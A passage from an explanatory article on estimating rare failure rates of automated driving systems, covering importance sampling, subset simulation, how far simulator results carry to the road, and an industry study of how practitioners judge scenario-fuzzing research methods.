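Here *f*(*x*) is 1 if scenario *x* ended in a failure and 0 otherwise, *p*(*x*) is how likely the scenario is in real traffic, and *q*(*x*) is how likely it was to be chosen for the test.

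For example, suppose a tester wants to know how often a car hits a pedestrian who crosses the road. In real traffic, 1% of pedestrians step out late. The tester makes them half of a test with 1,000 runs, with these results:

| Pedestrian | Share in traffic | Share in test | Weight | Runs | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps out late | 1% | 50% | 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 | 500 | 50 |
| Crosses normally | 99% | 50% | 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 | 500 | 0 |

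The car hit someone in 5% of the runs, but the weighted estimate of the collision rate is 50 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.001, or one in 1,000 crossings. A test of 1,000 crossings drawn at random from real traffic would have included, on average, only about ten late pedestrians and one collision, and it would have had a 37% chance of including no collisions.

The example also shows the main weakness of importance sampling, which works well only if the tester already knows roughly where the failures are. A single collision with a normally crossing pedestrian would have added 1.98/1,000 to the estimate, nearly tripling it. For 500 runs without a collision, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the share of these pedestrians the car hits, and a rate that high would make the total about seven times the estimate.

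The method also can't easily be added to a fuzzer such as DriveFuzz. The chance that DriveFuzz generates a particular scenario depends on which earlier variants it kept, so *q*(*x*) is hard to calculate. The tester also needs *p*(*x*), which requires traffic data that shows, for example, how often a fast car and a wet road occur together. AutoFuzz's scenarios have up to 47 parameters, so there are far more combinations than any data set could cover.

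Subset simulation looks more like a fuzzer's loop. It divides a rare failure into a series of less rare steps. Suppose one encounter in ten brings two cars within 10 metres of each other, one in ten of those brings them within 5 metres, one in ten of those within 2 metres, and one in ten of those ends in a collision. The collision rate is then

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. Each step is common enough to measure with a few hundred runs. With 500 runs per step, the whole estimate takes 2,000 runs. The same number of random encounters would have only about an 18% chance of including even one collision.

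To reach each step, the method makes small changes to the scenarios that reached the previous one, much as a fuzzer mutates its seeds. Unlike a fuzzer, it follows a rule that keeps the scenarios in proportion to real traffic. In the simplest version, if a change makes a scenario half as common, the method accepts the change only half the time.

In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) asked practitioners at a large automotive company about a version of fuzzing by Ji and colleagues, which learns from real recordings how cars follow one another. The practitioners said they already used similar techniques, and they saw the large number of parameters in a scenario as the main limitation.

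### From the simulator to the road

All these estimates describe the simulated car. They apply to the real car only if the simulator is accurate, and some simulated failures will not recur on the road. For instance, some of the bugs that DriveFuzz found were in the CARLA simulator.

Kim and colleagues argue that testing in a detailed simulator comes close to physical testing, and mention that major developers rely heavily on simulation before testing real cars. But they did not reproduce the bugs they found on a real vehicle and left this for future work. Developers confirmed some of the bugs, which shows that those defects are real but not that they would cause a collision on the road.

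Whether a failure found in simulation would also happen on the road probably depends on the type of bug. Behavior Agent fails to check the lane it is about to enter because of a mistake in its planning logic, and the same code would make the same mistake in a real car. The skid on a puddle depends on how CARLA models tyres and friction. Perception failures depend on how closely the simulated images resemble real camera images.

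Practitioners in the study by Song and colleagues made a similar distinction. One method they discussed puts a printed pattern on a pedestrian's clothes in CARLA to make an end-to-end system drive unsafely. The practitioners found this highly relevant because they had seen similar problems in practice, such as a system missing a pedestrian whose clothes blended into the background. They were more sceptical of a method that changes individual pixels in the camera images, because it is unclear whether a real camera would record such images.

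The simulated car can also differ from the real one in simpler ways. Li and colleagues warn that in simulation some systems accelerate too fast or too slowly, or can drive only within a narrow range of speeds, and that this can lead to wrong conclusions about how they handle dangerous situations.

Testers can use a track to find out whether a particular simulated failure also happens with a real car. Fremont and colleagues, cited by Kim and colleagues, use formal methods to generate scenarios for a real track. But even if every simulated failure recurred on the track, testers would not know how often those failures would happen in traffic, because the fuzzer or the testers chose the scenarios.

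### What industry makes of these methods

Song and colleagues also studied which research methods would be useful in industry. Four practitioners at the company proposed 12 open questions about testing driving systems, and five practitioners rated them from 1 to 5. The two highest-rated questions, both at 4.40, were how testing should change for end-to-end systems and how to argue that such testing is complete. How to check that a simulation is realistic came next, at 4.20.

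The researchers then searched for papers on the top two questions, chose 17 of the 1,389 they found, and presented them to 21 practitioners. Sixteen of the papers were about generating critical scenarios, and only one was about completeness.

The practitioners found AutoFuzz promising but hard to adopt. Many of the company's scenarios are recordings of real drives, which engineers can't freely change or search, and its infrastructure doesn't yet support large-scale simulation with arbitrary changes. To use AutoFuzz, the company would first have to rebuild its recordings as simulated scenarios.

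These recordings have an advantage over a fuzzer's scenarios because they come from real traffic. If the company collected them without favouring unusual events, they could show how common each situation is. The practitioners generally preferred methods that use such data. One such method, OSG, uses a model trained on real traffic to estimate how natural a scenario is and searches for scenarios with a chosen level of risk.

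They were less convinced by the reinforcement learning tool MORLOT. They found its scenarios hard to interpret and worried that searching for any broken requirement, such as speeding, would lead to unrealistic situations.

They considered CCTest highly valuable. It uses the car's braking distance and acceleration to calculate the hardest situation the car should still be able to handle. In their experience, differences between systems show up most clearly near this limit. Li and colleagues also recommend this kind of test.

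The study covers a single company, and the practitioners judged the methods from presentations without trying them out, so their answers are better evidence of what hinders adoption than of which method finds the most bugs.

Frequent software updates are another practical problem, because a failure rate measured on one version of a driving system may not hold for the next. The question of how to reuse safety evidence after an update received a rating of 3.80. The practitioners thought CoCoMagic might help with this. It runs two versions of a system on the same scenarios and searches for cases where one behaves worse than the other. It can show that an update has made something worse without data on how common the scenarios are.
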